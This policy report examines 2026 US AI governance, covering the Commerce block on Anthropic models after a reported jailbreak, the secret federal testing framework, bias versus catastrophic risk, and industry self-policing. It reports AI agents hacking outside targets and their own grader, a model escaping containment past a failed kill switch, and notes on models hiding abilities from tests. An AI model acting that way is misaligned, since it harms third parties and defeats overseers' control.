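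White House spokeswoman Liz Huston answered that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". There is a good case for giving the NSA the main role, because it knows how foreign spies attack networks and can test a model against secrets that a civilian laboratory may not see. But it has much less reason than a civilian laboratory to publish what it learns, and its expertise is in codes and computers, so other testers would need to check whether a model helps people make pathogens.

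#### The national security memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to adopt the most advanced models faster and from several suppliers. They must also test the systems they use for security and reliability, and prioritize research on making AI controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The memorandum replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

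Klare takes this as a sign of greater caution. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC takes nearly the opposite view and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum partly supports both views. Trump forbade unlawful surveillance and required tests, but he also told agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or restrict a system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

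That part looks like a response to the dispute with Anthropic. It protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war, but it could also punish a company for insisting on limits that safety advocates support. The testing requirements cover only what national security agencies use, so they do little for members of the public who use commercial models.

### The block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

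Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration imposed a licensing requirement on one company, Anthropic. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, without a licence. The rule applied even to Anthropic employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

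The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave users Fable's full hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the company was apparently Amazon.

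Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied this standard to everyone.

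Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this account, and the department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. The company also said it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before release. If so, officials already had the access they would later seek from other developers, but they had not agreed with Anthropic on how weak a safeguard must be before a model should be withdrawn.

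The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied partly on its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to keep American products from military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

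Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce regularly sends private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one this broadly. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

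#### Voluntary in name only?

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a general release on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress. The left-leaning think tank calls the system "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the June order had created an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

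They are right about the effect, at least for that summer. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days will find it hard to refuse a request. But this system did not set out what applicants had to do to get a licence, as licensing systems normally do.

| System | Do companies have to take part? | Do they know the standard in advance? | Can officials stop a release? |
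|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Biden's reporting duty | Yes, above a computing threshold | There was no standard to meet | No |
| Trump's June order | No | Only as far as officials share it | No |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |

The companies had reason to miss Biden's rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says the industry wanted a formal process but feared that pressing for one might lead the White House to impose more controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" and said they had nearly stopped new releases. That was a fair description of late June, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on sale within two weeks.

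### The framework that nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the document on time, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

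Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers would submit nearly finished models for review by officials from several agencies.

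The government would also keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them. Axios reported limits on employees' access, and Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might not be able to use the model freely during the review. If Nolan is right, the limits would address a danger that tests before public release often miss. One of the models in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule covering only models sold to the public would not have applied to it.

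The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials discussed them at the August meeting. Leaving them out makes some sense for Chinese models, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, but much less for American ones. If testers find a danger in a closed model after its release, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. The developer can't do that once people have downloaded a model's weights, so review before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones.

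The exclusion could also help or hurt open-weight developers competitively. They avoid a possible delay of a month or more, which helps those trying to catch up, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Secret rules that the largest companies helped edit fit Vance's Paris warning about regulatory capture better than Biden's published threshold did.

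### Does the reversal answer the charge of neglect?

Defenders of the administration can argue that it followed Thierer's "permissionless innovation" by waiting for a concrete threat. Mythos posed one in April, and by the end of June the government had ordered a classified benchmark, forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third model. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes new licensing, adds that CAISI was already testing frontier models rigorously without any new law. It is hard to call this neglect, especially when Thierer complains that Trump's system is becoming more burdensome than Biden's.

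This is a good answer to the charge that the administration does not care about misuse, but a weaker defence of the previous 15 months. Waiting for a threat to become concrete works only if the government can then respond well, which requires trained staff, agreed tests and a suitable legal power. The administration had a testing institute with $10 million a year, no agreed threshold, and an export law that Commerce had never applied to a model in this way. Khan blames the lack of preparation on officials' earlier "dismissiveness of the risks". Khan worked for Biden, but the improvised letter to Anthropic supports the criticism.

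Platformer argues that officials "should have taken these fears seriously all along". The reversal shows that safety advocates were right about one prediction, that models would become dangerously good at hacking. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, because Mythos's cyber abilities were what alarmed officials.

The June order has the same limit, because the NSA designates models according to their cyber abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control. Axios concluded that Trump's policy was "squarely focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety concerns".

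Federal testing is somewhat broader than the order. CAISI still has a mandate to test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, and officials could read "national security risks" in the August framework to include biological weapons. None of this covers bias, and nobody in the administration has suggested that it should.

#### Criticism from both sides

People who disagree about how much to regulate AI object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote of the August framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Thierer, who wants few rules, criticized a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t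 publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

Before Trump had signed anything, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations are a tool of policy and "not actually data-driven". She feared they would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Deciding what to test, and how bad a result must be to count as a failure, is indeed partly political. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that officials have done this, though outsiders would not know if they had.

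The block on Anthropic comes closest to testing Chowdhury's fear. The administration acted against a company it was already fighting in court, over a weakness that the company says its competitors share. But two weeks later it also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, which makes a simple vendetta less likely. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI only a request, though that may be because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. The public record is consistent with a real security scare, and also with one that officials acted on more readily because they disliked the company.

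#### The administration's answer

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the block before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that a member asked about a press account in which Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the block "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did assess the risk, it had more influence in June than its critics thought, although Trump's order did not mention it. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said that none was required to.

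A White House official, discussing the unpublished framework, told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That describes the policy more than it justifies it. The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to hide its abilities on known questions and attackers could learn which flaws officials worry about. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who may see a submitted model, how the government protects a company's secrets and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Officials could publish these rules and keep the test questions classified.

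Kessler told the committee that companies that ignore the voluntary process in the June order now know his bureau has other ways to restrict their models, according to S&P Global. The threat probably works on American companies that sell access to closed models, but it does nothing about the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 or an American open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

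## Has bias lost more ground than catastrophic risk, and do the two compete?

Bias has lost more ground than catastrophic risk since January 2025, because the hacking scare of 2026 led federal officials to resume testing advanced models and nothing similar has led them to resume work on bias. However, existing law still covers bias more than it covers catastrophic risk.

Some bias researchers think talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms. Experiments on the public mostly contradict this, and it probably doesn't explain what Trump's officials did. The two concerns more plausibly compete inside a small institute that has to choose what to test.

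### Catastrophic risk returns as "security"

The Commerce Department removed "safety" from its testing institute's name in June 2025 but kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had opposed the cuts planned that February, was pleased. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

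That work has since grown. Under Biden, the institute set up a taskforce with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to test models for national-security risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In June the House Science Committee advanced a Republican bill to write the institute into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would call the institute the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", according to the text the committee published (House Science Committee, 2026).

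Security usually means protection from attackers, such as foreign spies, criminals and terrorists. The word fits misuse better than loss of control, because a model may escape a test without an attacker's involvement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute focuses on "demonstrable risks", but it has also published research on AI agents that cheat on tests, which is relevant to loss of control.

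### Britain made a similar choice

Britain made the same change four months earlier. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team for criminal misuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

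Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He feared that nobody else in government had a plan for the harms the AI Safety Institute had promised to tackle. The technology department replied that bias had never been a priority for the AI Safety Institute, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). But Kraus points out that Britain had pledged in 2023 to study it. Both can be true if the institute promised to study bias but did little about it.

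British priorities reversed within a few years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British legislators and regulators at first concentrated on unfair outcomes from existing systems, while a small movement worried about future ones. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane".

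Kyle belongs to Britain's centre-left Labour Party, which has not campaigned against diversity programmes as Trump has, so the American quarrel over diversity can't be the only reason governments separate bias from security. A testing institute may simply want a narrower job. Kyle may also have wanted to please Washington, since he announced the change three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

Britain also narrowed its agenda less than the United States did. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, which keeps loss of control within the institute's work. A funding programme is a modest substitute for an institute's work on bias, but American officials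 were also cutting back such work in the enforcement agencies.

### Why security crosses party lines

A member of Congress can support testing AI models for biological weapons risks without taking a side in any existing political fight. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, jointly asked the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine state bills on the transparency of AI developers, four proposed by Democrats, four by Republicans and one by members of both parties.

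AI bias has become part of the dispute over diversity policy. Senator Cruz connected the two in April 2025, when he demanded documents from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had helped create an AI bill in Texas. He charged that "safety" standards served an agenda on race and gender, referring to the bill's original version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. The bill would also have made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination.

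In his letter to the group, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Cruz argued that the real aim of federal work on "fairness" and "trustworthy" AI was to police speech. His best evidence is NIST guidance from 2024 that listed "offensive or hateful language" and "stereotypical content" among the risks of generative AI. Officials who ask companies to reduce offensive language influence what people can read, but his objection doesn't apply to a law against hiring software that rejects qualified women.

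Cruz also noted that the group had promoted laws on AI bias as a way to prevent "catastrophic events". Describing bias and catastrophic risk in the same terms can lend bias research some of the urgency of catastrophic risk. It also lets opponents of diversity policy reject both together, as happened in March 2025 when NIST dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same research agreements. Officials could later return to hacking and weapons under the term "security" without reopening the argument about race.

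The two harms also look different to politicians. Anyone could die in a pandemic, whereas biased software mostly hurts particular groups, and employers pay to fix it. Claude Mythos also gave officials a vivid demonstration of the hacking danger, and they rarely get one of the harm from biased software.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if governments reserved the word "safety" for future catastrophes, they would exclude the experts who know most about present harms from their deliberations, and companies could advertise their concern for safety while resisting effective rules. The same could happen with the word "security".

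### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editorial's supporters argue that attention and money are limited, so an hour of a hearing spent on extinction is an hour not spent on wrongful arrests or unfair hiring. They add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical future than pay for harm their products do now.

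*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers have defined catastrophe in a way that leaves out the harms Black people already suffer. It quotes two prominent scientists who do rank the dangers. When an interviewer asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called AI that replaces humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

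Tegmark is right that an extinct population has no civil-rights problems. This is a reason to give extinction some weight, but how much depends on how likely extinction is and whether the proposed work would prevent it. It doesn't justify ignoring discrimination, and a government can pursue both aims.

People worried about catastrophe have a better answer. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually goes along with concern about others. Someone who learns that a company released a dangerous model may become more willing to believe that its hiring software is unfair, and to support rules for both.

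#### The test by Hoes and Gilardi

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the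 outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have worried less about immediate harms than the control group did. Mostly they did not:

| What participants rated after reading about extinction | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (five-point scale) | Up 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June |
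| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (five-point scale) | Up 0.18 in February; up 0.12 in June, which could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (ten-point scale) | Down 0.42 in May; up 0.11 in June, which could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (ten-point scale) | Up 0.36 in May and 0.07 in June, both of which could be chance |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck. After that correction, the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, but that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. Participants in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

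The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans stop caring about bias, but they don't show the effect of years of such coverage. A participant can also rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislator who gives one bill floor time has less for another. The experiments did not measure legislators' choices or agencies' budgets. CAISSI's budget was too small to hire many specialists in pathogens as well as many in hiring discrimination.

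#### Evidence from policy and research

The timing suggests that distraction by catastrophic risk was not the main cause of the federal retreat on bias. Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, two months after Vance had played down safety in Paris and a year before Mythos. Officials objected to the disparate-impact doctrine and did not argue that extinction was more urgent. Distraction is a more plausible explanation for the British decision, because Kyle said the institute was leaving out bias to concentrate on "the most serious risks".

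Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on safety, meaning the alignment and security of highly capable models, rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Papers on ethics, which includes bias, rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of the total also rose slightly. Safety research does not appear to have crowded out ethics research, although ethics might have grown faster if safety had attracted less money and talent.

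They have stronger evidence that safety researchers overlook race. Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. They classified most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety, which explains some of the gap, though they also checked the wording of abstracts separately. Few safety papers focused on catastrophic risk either, with only 28 mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods of controlling models. Safety researchers publish much of their work outside these conferences, so the count probably understates their interest in these risks.

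### What both groups could support

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics researchers wrote most of them. But researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable tests and weak governance, and develop auditing methods.

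Several measures would therefore help both:

| Measure | Use against bias | Use against misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A supplier reports that an update made its software reject more women | A developer reports that a model broke out of a test |
| Outside audits | Auditors compare results for different groups | Auditors try to get past a model's safeguards |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee reveals that managers ignored a disparity | An employee reveals that managers skipped a weapons test |

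Existing laws usually address either bias or catastrophic risk. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel, according to the German Marshall Fund, but that law does not cover a small company that sells tenant-screening software. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but those audits would not reveal whether a chatbot helps with a cyberattack. A broader law could give both kinds of auditors the same access rights and protection from retaliation, but the audits would still require different experts.

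### Where their aims conflict

Catastrophic-risk groups want officials to watch the few companies that build the most powerful models. Civil-rights groups also need rules for the thousands of employers, landlords and hospitals that use much simpler software. A law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power might satisfy the Center for AI Safety without helping a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software.

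Officials have good reason to keep some results of weapons tests secret, but a bias audit is most useful when rejected applicants and their lawyers can read it. If intelligence agencies run most federal testing, catastrophic-risk groups may get better tests without civil-rights groups getting anything they can use.

Safeguards can cause bias. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. A company that tightened its filters to prevent misuse could block more of these users' harmless requests. Developers can test for this before releasing a safeguard, but only if they count these errors when judging its quality.

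Political strategy may divide the groups most. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to seek American cooperation by talking about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead of "AI safety". That list does not include bias. An advocate who follows this advice may win Republican votes for a model-testing bill, but would give civil-rights groups little reason to help pass it.

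Even someone who cares only about catastrophe would be mistaken to leave out present harms altogether. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public better than warnings about extinction. They did not focus on racial bias, so their results do not show that mentioning it would win more support.

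Mutual distrust makes a joint campaign harder. Silva and Oduro endorse an argument that the AI safety movement has its intellectual roots in eugenics, which few people in that movement would accept. Their count of papers shows that safety researchers neglect race, but can't show why. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against both attributing bad intent to the field's founders and dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do. Groups could still support the same whistleblower bill without settling this dispute.

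## Can AI companies be left to police themselves?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). President Trump called the fears "a hoax". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a promise that the companies would police themselves.

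Companies can do a good deal without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators unusual access within about two months of Amodei's essay, faster than a federal agency normally writes a rule. But companies are least likely to keep a safety promise when doing so would lose them customers, and nobody is responsible for enforcing the one they made in September.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

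Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and because he feared that recursive self-improvement, in which companies use models to build the next models, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He considered this process the main cause of the faster progress.

His other reason was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry rather than a measurement, so it carries limited weight.

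He also said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing either. Now the models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. These measures would not halt the training of new models. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also asked for a national law requiring tests and letting the government block unsafe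 models, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, as did Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company.

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", Garekar reported. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said he would support any company that chose to slow down because it found its unreleased models frightening, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish motive, because they could face huge product-liability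 claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

### When can one company slow down alone?

Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train or release a model. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. By the end of September it had also paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and a kill switch failed, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

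Competition can still punish a company for slowing down. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year when they move at the same pace. If only one slows down, $6 billion of its profit goes to the faster rival. Each company that races also risks causing an accident, and the resulting lawsuits and public anger cost both companies an average of $1 billion a year, whichever one is to blame. These invented figures give the following profits, in billions of dollars:

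| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 15 |
| **Company A races** | A earns 15, B earns 3 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever B does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if B slows down, and 8 instead of 3 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and each earns 8, even though each would have earned 10 if both had slowed down.

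Trump asked why an industry would ask for rules. A rule that slowed both companies would raise their profits, so their executives could want one for purely selfish reasons. Customers may prefer the race because it brings faster improvements and lower prices, so the companies' requests for rules warrant some suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what worries people who think he wants a cartel.

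The result depends on how much business a company loses by slowing down. If that loss were less than $1 billion in this example, each company would slow down without waiting for the other. The loss might be that small when the delay is short, the company is far ahead, or its customers are banks and hospitals that care more about security than about having the newest model. OpenAI's decisions in August and September show that companies sometimes accept the loss. But OpenAI made those decisions after its agents had broken into another company, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do before an accident.

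A company that slows down alone may also do little for the public if a rival takes the lead. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

#### What liability would change

In the example, racing earns a company $5 billion more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. Suppose liability law exposed each racing company to a 5% chance every year of having to pay $120 billion in damages for an accident. The expected cost of $6 billion would exceed the gain from racing, so each company would do better to slow down even if the other raced. Liability that strong would make Sacks's advice work, because nobody would need an agreement or a regulator's permission.

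It is much less certain that the real threat is that strong, because it can be hard to trace an injury to a particular developer. The companies' size strengthens the threat somewhat. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. A company worth that much has a great deal to lose, though still less than the worst disasters would cost.

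#### Why companies may need permission after all

A company is free to slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which protects customers from such deals. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks's argument does not address this problem.

The government could help without writing safety rules. For example, the Justice Department could tell companies in advance that it does not plan to sue over a particular agreement. It could readily give this assurance for an agreement to share warnings about dangerous behaviour, but should look much harder at an agreement on release dates, which would be more useful to a cartel.

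The administration did take up a small part of Amodei's international proposal. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it does not slow AI development.

### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative to a coordinated slowdown was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which made promises to Biden's White House in 2023, are not among the signatories.

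The companies promised four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It watches for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
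2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of directors.** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

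If a model under test finds an open route to the internet and starts probing a stranger's server, the internal controls should raise an alarm and cut the connection. The checking team should already have staged a fake escape to test the alarm, and the outside auditor should have repeated the exercise. If engineers had ignored earlier alarms, the directors should have heard about it. Checks like these might have helped Anthropic, which took about seven months to notice that one of its models had attacked an outside system in January.

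The accord improves on the promises of 2023, which focused on testing models before release. It also covers training, so it applies to unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

However, the companies did not promise to hold back a model that fails, or say how dangerous a model must be before they would stop training it. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The signatories also left bias out of the dangers they named, although companies had promised in 2023 to prioritize research on it.

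#### Who enforces it?

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. TechSpot found no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and wrote that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

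Trump also said that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but the signed text provides only for a committee of each company's own directors. Some of those directors will be more independent than others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

American companies already have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress gave this structure legal force in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors and making it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI companies have adopted the structure, but without the inspectors or the penalties.

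Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor would still be taking a legal risk. Most of the accord is too vague to support such a case, because a company and its critics can honestly disagree about whether its controls are "robust".

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance used the unveiling to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

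On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its stated job is to coordinate AI policy across the government, according to Open Magazine. That could be useful, since Commerce, the NSA and the White House had all acted on advanced models in 2026 without always involving one another. But coordinating departments doesn't enforce companies' promises. A coordinator can ask an agency to use its existing powers, and no agency has a specific power to enforce the accord.

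### Have companies kept their word?

The best measurement is still Wang, Huang and colleagues' scoring of the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored 83%, which shows that a company could keep most of them, and the companies that scored below the 52% average faced no legal penalty.

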